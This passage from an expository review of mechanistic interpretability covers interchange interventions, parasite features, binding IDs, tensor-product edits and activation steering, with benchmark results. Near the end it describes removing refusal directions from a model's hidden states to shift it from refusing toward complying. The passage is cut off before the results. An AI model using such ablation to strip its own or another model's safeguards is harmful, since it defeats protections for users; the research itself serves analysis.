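|---|---|---|---|---|---|
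| Position of the answer | Gemma-2 2B | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| City's continent | Gemma-2 2B | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| City's language | Gemma-2 2B | 63 (70) | 53 (57) | 52 (56) | 46 (56) |
| City's country | Gemma-2 2B | 57 (67) | 50 (64) | 48 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Carried one | Llama-3.1 8B | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |

DAS did best overall, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because only DAS learns its features from the causal model. Its result for the position of the answer is impressive. The position points to something else in the prompt, and changing it redirects the model to another option. The scores for a city's country are much weaker, and even the best layer is only 17 points above an edit that does nothing. It is hard to copy a country without also copying the continent and the language, perhaps because the three are closely related.

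Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of success for the carried one in Llama and none in Gemma. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Researchers have continued to apply DAS to new questions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses it to study how models keep track of the right pronoun for a person. The carried one has become a test case for whether a successful edit can be trusted.

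### Edits through a dormant pathway

The earlier network with the hidden state (x, 0, x) ignores the first entry and outputs twice the second plus the third. Adding (1, 1, 0) changes its output from 4 to 6 through the dormant second entry. DAS could learn exactly this edit. The hidden states for 4 and 6 differ by (2, 0, 2), and the component of that difference along (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0). Swapping along this direction gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 1. Swapping the third entry also has an IIA of 1, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two swaps.

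Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues call such cases interpretability illusions. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Zhengxuan Wu, who led the Alpaca study, replied with colleagues in 2024 that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore.

To illustrate the reply, suppose a network's hidden state is (x, x) and the next layer reads only the second entry. The hidden state varies along (1, 1), so a swap in that direction produces a state that occurs in normal use, even though changing the first entry has no effect. An ignored direction is therefore not enough to discredit an edit. A better sign of an illusion is that the part that affects the output never varies in normal use, like the middle entry of (x, 0, x).

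Sutter and colleagues show that this sign can be missing too. Suppose a hidden state has one entry for the gender of a sentence's subject, which the next layer ignores, and one for its number. The model writes "are" if the second entry is positive and "is" otherwise. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both take "is". The difference between them is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Replacing the diagonal part of "the man" with that of "the woman" gives (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The opposite swap turns "the woman" into (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". Every swap between sentences whose subjects differ in gender fits a causal model in which feminine subjects take plural verbs, although English has no such rule. The number entry is not dormant, because it makes the model write "are" whenever a sentence has a plural subject.

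They call the result a parasite feature, and they found one for this absurd rule in the language model Pythia-1b. Their alignments were slightly more flexible than those of standard DAS because they followed the rotation with stretching and skewing in two dimensions. They also prove that rotations alone can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

The same alignments found a "carried one" in Llama-3.1-8b, where rotations had failed. Swapping it changed the tens digit as the causal model predicts. To check whether Llama uses it, the researchers moved hidden states to many points in the two-dimensional plane the alignment had found and recorded how the answer changed. One direction in the plane separated problems with a carry from those without, but moving hidden states in the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. For a real feature (whether a sentence's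 subject is singular or plural), the two directions could coincide. Removing the plane from the hidden state reduced Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. Many sums need a carry, so removing the real variable should reduce accuracy much more.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal test isn't conclusive by itself. But together with the map of the plane, it is strong evidence that the edit succeeded for the wrong reason. Llama may still represent the carry in some other way.

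### What if the alignment can be any function?

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace, which a rotation can expose. Some variables may be stored in more complicated ways, and the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function in place of the rotation R. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions, some such function matches any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, so the test could not distinguish between algorithms.

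This is possible because of two of the assumptions. Different inputs always give different hidden states, and every possible output has some hidden state that produces it. An unrestricted alignment function can therefore carry out the whole algorithm. It identifies each input from its hidden state, computes what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supplies a hidden state that yields that answer.

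The theorem covers only networks that solve their task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that can't. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With a flexible alignment, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on untrained language models, which can't do this task.

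However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists for a known set of inputs. The flexible alignment failed when the researchers tested it on names that were not used in training. This is the same problem as memorised pairs in the symbolic formula, and a similar remedy is to test on combinations that were not used in the fit. The remedy is only partial because the result depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The flexible alignments still worked on new sentences when the names were familiar.

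Restricting the alignment to rotations also helps. On the name task, rotations scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their IIA during training roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear alignments when there is reason to think a feature is linear. When there isn't, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and the parasite features show that even a little extra flexibility can mislead.

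### Training on outputs or on hidden states

DAS is trained to find edits that work, whereas DISCOVER doesn't use the network's outputs in training. In the example of the man and the woman, a formula that reconstructs the hidden states gives (2, 0) for the change from one subject to the other. This changes only the ignored entry, so the verb stays the same, and the researcher correctly concludes that gender doesn't control the verb. DAS's training favours the diagonal instead. Its success on the kind of swap it was trained on is partly a result of that training, and only tests of a different kind can show that the network itself uses the variable.

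Training on outputs lets DAS ignore hidden-state variation that doesn't affect the task. DAS can also look for intermediate results, such as the outcome of a comparison.

But DAS reveals less about structure than the symbolic formula does. A subspace for "the subject of the sentence" shows where to copy a noun from one run to another. It doesn't show whether the same noun has a related vector when it is the object, so it can't be used to calculate the vector for a combination that no run has produced. The formula predicts that vector, and the withheld-pair tests check the prediction.

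Mueller and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include symbolic formulas, and RAVEL would be a demanding test for them. A formula with one filler for each word would replace Paris with Tokyo as a whole and score about 50%. To change only the continent, it would need separate terms for a city's attributes, such as "Europe" in the role "continent of the city named". Researchers could also compare the formula with DAS by applying both to the subject of a sentence in the same model. If the formula's edit vectors lay inside the subspace that DAS finds, two methods with different training signals would have located the same representation.

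## Which other symbolic descriptions support edits?

Besides fillers in roles and the variables of a causal model, researchers have described hidden states with tags that pair words, the squares of a game board, if-then rules, and beliefs about the state of an automaton (a simple machine with a few internal states). Most of these descriptions come with an edit that tests them, and several of the edits use nearly the same algebra as constituent surgery.

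### Tags that pair people with countries

If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a language model can answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives. To do this, it must have recorded which person goes with which country. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that the model gives each pair a tag, or "binding ID". Alice and France share one tag, Bob and Thailand share another, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's tag.

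The hidden state for a country is then a sum of two vectors, one for the country and one for tag number k:

h(country) = f(country) + b(k)

Hidden states for people have the same form. Each word has its own hidden state here, so no single sum has to hold two countries with two tags, and adding the tag instead of multiplying by it does not bring back the binding problem. The linearly transformed TPR can also express this code. If every filler and role vector has an extra entry equal to 1, their tensor product contains the entries of f and of b separately, and W can add them.

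To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the second country's hidden states and the first's over 500 samples. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves b(2) − b(1). Adding this vector to the first country's hidden states and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags and leave the countries in place. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b then answered correctly according to the original text:

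| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors on the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two possible answers, so a merely confused model would score about 0.5. A score near 0 means the model almost always gave the other person's city. The fourth row is even better evidence, because two edits that only damaged the hidden states would not cancel out.

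The tags also partly transfer between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, the researchers erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). Adding tags from the same task raised accuracy to 0.88, tags from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71, and tags from short biographies raised it to only 0.47. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, but they also found a question-answering task that relied on a different mechanism.

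### Order of mention as a direction

A tag has to be some kind of vector. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tag largely reflects the order in which the text mentions things. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes. One text starts with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and the question is what Box Z contains.

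The researchers took the hidden states of the box's name in the question and looked for the directions in which they vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order they were mentioned. Moving Box Z's hidden state one step along this direction should change the answer from "coffee" to "stone", moving it two steps should change the answer to "map", and so on.

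The paper shows the answers for three texts with six edits each, and 15 of the 18 are as expected. Each of the three errors is a neighbouring item, such as a repeated "map" where "coat" should follow. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can land in the same range twice or skip one. A TPR can give "third" and "fourth" unrelated role vectors, whereas here they are neighbouring points along a single direction.

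The direction could have recorded how many tokens came before the box rather than the box's order, since the two usually rise together. To separate them, the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the text. This changes every token's position but not the order of the boxes. The value along the direction followed the order closely and was almost unrelated to token position.

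When each person has several attributes, identifying an attribute takes two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. If "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" is followed by a sentence that says Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin, "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second relation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, predicts both numbers from two to five dimensions of the hidden state in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Plotted in two dimensions, the attributes form a rough grid, with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

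They then asked questions of the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" and shifted the relation number of "Perm" or the person number of "Jose" by one. This made the expected new answer more likely and the old one less likely. Disturbing the hidden states along the grid's directions also reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. The paper measures the effect of shifting a number as the change in the model's score for each answer, so these results can't be compared directly with the success rates of the edits in GPT-OSS.

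### Three ways to find the answer

Order becomes less reliable as a list gets longer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tests this by copying the last token's hidden state from one run into another, just before the model retrieves its answer. This is activation patching rather than a calculated edit, but the researchers designed the pairs of texts so that each hypothesis about the hidden state predicts a different answer.

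Suppose the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The copied state comes from "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. Three kinds of information could be in it:

- **Position.** If it contains "the second pair", the model should answer "jam".
- **The name in the question.** If it contains "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism.
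- **A pointer to the answer.** If it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie", which they call the reflexive mechanism.

When Gemma-2-2b processed a list of 20 groups of words, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from groups near the right position, as if the model stored position only imprecisely. The name and the pointer identified single groups much more precisely.

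Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the model's score for group i:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; P, σ) + w_L · [i = L] + w_R · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on P, with a width σ that depends on the position. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The formula scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement with the model's probabilities. A version with only a sharp position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

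The pointer is needed because information in these models flows only from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state for "tea" can contain "Tim", but the one for "Tim" can't contain "tea". If the question is "Who loves tea?", "tea" therefore can't lead directly to "Tim". The weights are consistent with this explanation. Removing the lexical term lowered the score to 0.75 when the answer was the last word in its group, but only to 0.94 when it was the first. Removing the pointer lowered the score to 0.92 when the answer was last and 0.69 when it was first.

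The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It suggests that an edit to order alone would often miss its target in the middle of a long list. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps used lists of only two or three pairs, so every item was at or next to an end. The lexical mechanism also fits the pair-based roles in GPT-OSS, which place a term for each earlier word in the hidden states of later words.

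### The squares of a game board

Othello has a more obvious set of fillers and roles than ordinary text. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each square is empty or holds a disc belonging to the current player or the opponent. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer Transformer that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million game transcripts, without receiving a picture of the board. Earlier work had found that a linear classifier for each square can read the state of the board from OthelloGPT's hidden states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether these classifiers have a common structure.

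Their probe treats squares as roles and the three possible states as fillers. DISCOVER starts from the symbols and predicts the hidden state, but this probe runs the other way. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned table M to get a matrix B, and then scores state c for square s by

score(s, c) = r_s · B f_c

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe decodes the board with 99% accuracy, the same as the separate classifiers. A three-way version with separate vectors for rows and columns is also almost perfectly accurate.

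Lee and colleagues turn an opponent's disc into the current player's by calculating r_s ⊗ (f_new − f_old), converting this change in B back into a change in the hidden state, and adding it at every layer. They then compare the moves that OthelloGPT predicts to be legal with the legal moves on the altered board. On 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. But they tried a range of edit strengths for each test position. If they kept the best one, as this procedure implies, the test was easier than surgery in GPT-OSS, where the formula fixes the size of each edit.

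Edits from the separate classifiers worked just as well, so the success of the edits isn't evidence for a TPR over 64 unrelated descriptions. The probe has 56,582 parameters, which is 42% fewer than the 98,304 in the separate classifiers but only about 14% fewer than they need. A classifier with three options needs only two directions, because only differences between scores matter, so 128 directions of 512 numbers, or 65,536 parameters, are enough for the whole board.

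The same count explains another result. In a version with 64 numbers per square, the separate classifiers' directions matched those calculated from the probe almost perfectly. That version has room for 64 × 2 = 128 directions, so it can reproduce any set of classifiers, just as a formula with long enough vectors can memorise pairs. The three-way version can too, since it has room for 8 × 8 × 2 = 128. The smaller probe gives better evidence for shared structure, because 104 directions are enough and its learned vectors for the squares form a curved surface on which rows and columns are visible. Fitting the probe without some combinations of square and state would be a stronger test.

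Evidence from Othello somewhat eases the concern that edits act through dormant pathways. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained a classifier for each square on the hidden states of the fifth layer, removed the directions it used, and trained a new one. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. The hidden states therefore contain no second linear copy of a square's state that an edit could leave unchanged or activate by accident.

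### A decoder that mainly reads

The Hyperdimensional Probe uses one of the vector codes related to the TPR. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, give each of 2,996 words a random vector of 4,096 entries, all +1 or −1. They bind two words by multiplying matching entries. The analogy "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso" becomes

y = sign(Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso)

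Multiplying y by the vector for Mexico recovers peso plus some noise, because a vector of +1s and −1s multiplied by itself gives all 1s.

A language model's hidden states don't have this form, so the researchers trained a neural network with at least 55 million parameters to translate hidden states into it. They gave six language models analogies without the last word, translated the hidden states of the last token, and unbound the result. The word most similar to the unbound result was correct 83% of the time on average. For analogies with numbers, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe usually found nothing.

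The 83% may overstate what the language models' hidden states contain. The translator learned from the same word pairs as the test, in a different sentence template, so it could recognise "Mexico" in the hidden state and supply "peso" from its own training. Bronzini and colleagues checked that scrambled hidden states and unrelated words give poor results, but a translator that had memorised the pairs would pass both checks. Testing it on countries absent from its training would show whether it relies on memorised pairs.

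An edit would also help, but the main method only translates representations into symbols and not back, which the paper acknowledges rules out a causal test. A supplementary experiment uses a two-way version to steer a model's text, so the approach can support edits in principle, though the 83% figure doesn't measure how well they work.

### Writing an if-then rule into a model

A symbolic method can also read a symbol from the hidden state, apply a rule to it and write the result back. *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation* (Kalajdzievski, 2025) does this for rules of the form "if P, then Q", where P is a property of the prompt, such as "this request is harmful", and Q is a behaviour, such as "refuse".

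The method needs two vectors. The vector p detects the condition and comes from the average hidden state of prompts with the property, after removing the part that points in the same direction as the average for prompts without it. The vector q produces the behaviour. It is the average hidden state when the model shows the behaviour minus the average when it should but doesn't. At one layer, the method adds

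q · step(p·h − t)

where the step function is 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, and t is a threshold. So the model receives the whole of q if the condition seems to hold and nothing if it doesn't.

A second version leaves out the threshold and adds the matrix q ⊗ p to the layer's weights. Since (q ⊗ p)h = (p·h)q, the layer's output includes more of q the more the hidden state h resembles p. This is the same operation as unbinding in a tensor product representation (TPR), with the behaviour q as the filler and the condition p as the role.

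Kalajdzievski tested rules in Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 layers, using 100 training examples for each. The table gives accuracy as a percentage:

| Method | Spotting false answers | Declining unanswerable questions | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Rule with threshold | 83.0 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| Rule added to the weights | 84.7 | 79.9 | 94.8 |
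| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5 | 78.6 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 98.9 | 61.9 | 99.8 |

Fine-tuning did clearly better on two tasks, but on those two it lowered the model's score on a general conversation test from 7.30 to 6.72 and 6.93. With the rules, the score stayed between 7.25 and 7.43.

A fourth rule, "if this is a maths problem, reason step by step", shows the effect of the condition. Kalajdzievski measured accuracy as a percentage of what the same model achieved when explicitly told to reason in steps. The original model scored 55.5%, and the rule raised this to 72.2%. Adding q to every prompt also gave 72.2%, but it lengthened answers to other questions from about 48 tokens to 100. The rule hardly changed their length.

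The symbols in these rules have no parts. A rule can detect that a prompt is harmful, but it doesn't distinguish who would harm whom, because p is a single direction. In principle, implication and negation are enough to build any formula of propositional logic, but the experiments tested only single rules and pairs of the form "if P, then Q, and if not P, then not Q".

### Beliefs about an automaton

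In all the descriptions so far, a symbol is either present or absent. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, edit probabilities instead. They trained small four-layer Transformers on the output of two automata that react to each other. Each automaton changes state at random, and only the symbols it produces are visible. The best possible predictor therefore keeps a belief about each automaton, consisting of a probability for each of its three states, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

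For the main pair of automata, one belief is a list of three probabilities and the other is a list of four. A belief about both automata together has 12 entries, but the researchers prove that if the two beliefs start out independent, the joint belief always remains their tensor product. A network can therefore store the two lists side by side without losing information. This takes 5 dimensions instead of 11, since the probabilities in each list add up to 1. In a larger system with five automata, storing the beliefs separately reduces the number of dimensions from 59,048 to 40, and the trained networks used about as many dimensions as the separate beliefs require.

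The hidden state then has one term for each automaton:

h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the beliefs and the matrices E₁ and E₂ convert them into hidden-state vectors. To change only the first belief, Ehrlich and colleagues add E₁(b₁′ − b₁), with b₁′ taken from another sequence. This is constituent surgery with a list of probabilities as the filler and an automaton as the role. They found it crucial to fit these matrices from beliefs to hidden states, the direction that DISCOVER also uses. Probes that run the other way sometimes relied on minor directions that mirrored the belief but had little effect on the output.

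The score compares the network's prediction with that of an ideal predictor that holds the new belief about one automaton and the old belief about the other. An edit with no effect scores 0%, a perfect edit scores 100%, and these edits scored about 98%. Mixtures of the old and new beliefs also worked, producing predictions in between, which would be unlikely if the network had only memorised particular beliefs.

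The edits were much less reliable when one of the automata was a simple nonunifilar source. Scores fell to between 69% and 90% in three cases and to −41% in a fourth, where the edit left the prediction further from the target than it was without the edit. Removing the part of that edit that overlapped with the other automaton's belief raised that score only to 14%. The researchers don't know why these cases fail.

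Even the successful edits test only the last step of the computation. Ehrlich and colleagues changed the hidden state after the final layer, when the network only has to rescale it and convert it into probabilities for the next symbol. The results show that the network uses the two beliefs separately when it makes that prediction. An edit at an earlier layer, followed by several more symbols, would test whether the network also updates an edited belief correctly.

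## How do symbolic edits compare with activation patching and steering?

Most researchers who edit hidden states don't use a symbolic description. They either copy a hidden state from another run (activation patching) or add a vector that makes some behaviour more likely (activation steering). If hidden states are TPRs, both methods add differences between filler-role pairs, as constituent surgery does.

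### Copying a hidden state and calculating the copy

Activation patching needs a base prompt, whose answer the researcher wants to change, and a source prompt. At a chosen layer and token, the patch is

h_base ← h_source

and the remaining layers continue from the copied state. The copy carries over everything in the source state, so researchers usually pick two prompts that differ in a single respect. In the example from the first section, one prompt begins "the actor will see the student" and the other "the linguist will see the student".

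Under a TPR, the terms that the two prompts share cancel when one state is subtracted from the other:

h_source − h_base = W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

Constituent surgery adds this vector, so a researcher with a fitted formula can skip the run on the source prompt. Zhang and McCoy calculated patches for every layer and all 14 tokens of the prompt in three language models. They compared the results with those of ordinary patches, scoring each patch by how far it moved the model's behaviour towards its behaviour on the source prompt.

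| Model | Correlation between the two sets of scores | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.0005 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.0014 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.0010 |

The correlations are this high partly because neither patch has any effect at many layers and tokens. For example, the first "the" comes before the word that changes, so its hidden state is the same in both runs. The tiny average differences are better evidence that the calculated patches work like real ones.

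The success of these patches, like that of other edits, doesn't rule out memorised pairs. The filler vectors had 128 entries and the sentences used only 82 different words, so every word could have had its own entry.

The formula also saves less computation than it seems to, because it replaces the source run but takes many runs to fit. In the paper's other experiments on sentences, the fits used 23,717 of the 29,645 possible sentences. A calculated patch is most useful for a combination of words that nobody has run through the model.

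### How to make a steering vector

Steering usually targets a broad property of the text, such as its topic, sentiment or style. The simplest recipe takes texts with the property and texts without it, averages the hidden states in each group, and subtracts:

w = (average h with the property) − (average h without it)

While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector at some layer, usually for every token:

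h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength. Suppose two glowing film reviews have the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two scathing ones have (−1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (0, 2), so their difference w is (4, 0). The second entry varies for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and averaging cancels that variation. Adding half of w (α = 0.5) to the hidden state (2, 5) of a lukewarm review gives (4, 5), which raises the first entry to the average for glowing reviews and leaves the second unchanged.

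The two groups can also be the same prompts with and without an instruction. To make a vector for a lowercase style, *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,014 ordinary questions with and without a request such as "Answer in lowercase". It then added the vector while the model answered new questions that contained no such request.

### When a steering vector is a symbolic edit

If the hidden states are TPRs, averaging them averages the fillers in each role. The steering vector is then

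w = W Σ (f̄⁺ − f̄⁻) ⊗ r

where the sum runs over all roles, f̄⁺ is the average filler vector in role r among the texts with the property, and f̄⁻ is the average among the others. (A role that a text leaves empty counts as zero.) If the two groups differ in only one role, the sum has one term. If they also have a fixed filler each in that role, w is exactly the vector for constituent surgery.

The two-letter strings from the first section illustrate this. Their hidden states were (2, 0, 5) for AA, (2, 1, 3) for AB, (1, 0, 3) for BA and (1, 1, 1) for BB. A steering vector for "starts with A" is the average of the first two minus the average of the last two:

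(2, 0.5, 4) − (1, 0.5, 2) = (1, 0, 2)

Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the input contains. Suppose the vector changes the first letter from B to A. Adding it to BA gives (2, 0, 5), the state for AA, just as surgery would. Adding it to AB, which already starts with A, gives (3, 1, 5). No string has this state, and unbinding its first position returns 2f_A − f_B. Surgery would leave AB unchanged, because it subtracts the existing first letter before adding the new one.

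A broad property such as topic affects the fillers of many roles at once. In texts about baseball, "pitcher", "bat" and "inning" appear as subjects, objects and in other roles, so the steering vector for baseball blends many words in many positions. Adding it can make all of these words somewhat more likely without putting any of them in a particular position. This works for changing the topic, but not for turning "The spy helped the poet" into "The astronaut helped the poet".

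Measurements on real vectors support the link for a single role. Zhang and McCoy replaced one occupation with another as the subject of a sentence and measured how the sentence's vector changed in the embedding model ModernBERT. Across sentences with different verbs and objects, these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. The change calculated from the formula had a similarity of 0.94 to the measured changes.

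If each real change is a shared vector plus its own unrelated deviation, and has similarity c to the shared vector, then two real changes have similarity c² to each other. Two real changes have similarity 0.89, so each should have similarity 0.94 to the shared vector. The formula's change has the same similarity to the real changes, so the formula seems to have found the shared vector. Averaging over many sentences, as steering does, should find it too.

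A researcher could build a set of such edits by averaging. With 80 nouns in two positions, this would take 160 averages, one for each noun in each position. Adding the difference between two averages for the same position would replace one noun with the other. These averages amount to a formula that stores each noun-position pair separately. A TPR also makes predictions for pairs that have no examples to average.

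Steering can also be narrow, because the choice of examples determines how specific a steering vector is. As described in the previous section, Feng and Steinhardt used tag vectors to swap which person goes with which country, and those vectors were differences averaged over 500 samples.

### Probes and autoencoder features from the same formula

Researchers often look for directions to steer along with linear probes, which are classifiers that calculate a score for each possible answer by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. Zhang and McCoy derive such a matrix from the fitted formula by combining the steps for reading a filler back out of a hidden state. For role j, this gives

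scores = F(u_j · W⁺(h − b))

Here W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, u_j is the unbinding vector for the role, the dot stands for unbinding, and F is a table with one filler vector per row. Each step is linear, so together they form a single linear probe that requires no further training.

This method always recovered the subject from EmbeddingGemma's vectors but was less accurate than a trained probe for ModernBERT. In other networks, derived and trained probes tend to fail in the same cases. In a small recurrent network that reverses sequences, the trained probe for the first number was right 58.7% of the time and the derived one 57.3%. The network reversed every test sequence correctly, so its hidden state contained the first number even when the probes failed to recover it.

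Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to construct a sparse autoencoder, with one feature for each of the 159 pairs of word and role in their sentences. The activity of the feature for "actor as subject" is the dot product of the vector for "actor" with the filler that unbinding returns for the subject. They measured how often a feature was more active on a sentence containing its pair than on one without it. The constructed features scored between 94.9% and almost 100% across six models, compared with 72.5% to 97.9% for those of ordinary autoencoders. The constructed features had an advantage, because the formula starts with a list of the pairs, which ordinary autoencoders have to learn.

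The constructed autoencoders reproduced the hidden states with an average R² of 0.96. For Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder reached 0.99, but the formula reached only 0.71 on the same hidden states. An autoencoder starts from the hidden state and has to compress and restore it, whereas the formula has to predict it from the words. A nearly perfect reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the words and roles account for everything in the state.

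These derivations show that one formula can yield several tools that researchers had treated separately. They add little evidence for the tensor product over its main rival, a formula that stores every pair separately, because that formula would also yield probes and features. They do suggest caution about steering with features. If a feature stands for "actor as subject", increasing it adds the actor without removing the old subject, so the role holds a blend of the two.

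### How well does steering work?

The most widely used test is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the steering methods receive 144 examples, half of which contain the concept. The steered model then answers ordinary instructions, and another language model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0.

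The benchmark also tests whether each method can detect the concept in a text. The detection column gives the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA (small added matrices) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
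| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A difference of averages detects concepts better than any other method in the benchmark, but at steering it scores barely a quarter as much as a plain instruction. The gap is even clearer for probes. A direction that reveals a property is evidently not always good for changing it, so a symbolic formula that researchers have tested only by reading words out may not work well for editing.

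Later work found that the benchmark had underrated autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled steering scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using tagged posts from Stack Exchange and came close to LoRA's score, but fell short of prompting. They add that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The prompting result seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated it on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, compared with 1.07 to 1.08 in the original.

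In October 2026, Cai and colleagues tested steering on a wider range of tasks, using three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the success rate in percent for three of these tasks.

| Task | Model | No steering | Best steering method | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a style or format rule | Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 39.3 | 95.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 28.0 | 90.9 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.5 | 34.0 | 89.9 |
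| Using tools over several turns | Qwen3-8B | 8.3 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH500) | Qwen3-8B | 81.4 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 50.4 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Steering's small lead over prompting in several rows is not much of a success. The 10.5% for Qwen3-8B is 63 successful conversations out of 600, compared with 57 for prompting, and its gain in mathematics over no steering is 8 problems out of 280. The "best" column also shows only the highest score among five or six methods, which makes steering look better than any one method a user could have chosen in advance.

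The first task combines five rules, and the results vary widely between them. Steering did best at producing lowercase text, but it never made a model end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", whichever method or model Cai and colleagues tried. This makes sense in terms of fillers and roles. Lowercase applies equally to every token, so adding the same vector everywhere can produce it. A fixed closing sentence needs particular words in a particular order at a particular place, and a constant vector doesn't specify a place. Symbolic edits haven't passed this test either. Their formulas describe text the model has already read, and have no role for the last sentence of an answer it has yet to write.

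### Do the effects stay on target?

Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions for every steering method they tested. Some of the losses in the newer benchmark are severe. One vector for shorter reasoning cut the length of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions by 23%, but the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 34%. Asking the model for shorter reasoning cut the length by 30%, and 47% of the answers were correct.

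Steering one behaviour can also change others. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied five reasons for refusing a request, such as copyright and deception. For each, they found two directions that separate refusing from complying and removed them from the hidden state instead of adding a vector. The table shows how much this changed the model's preference between the words "REFUSE" and "COMPLY", measured as a difference in log-probability.
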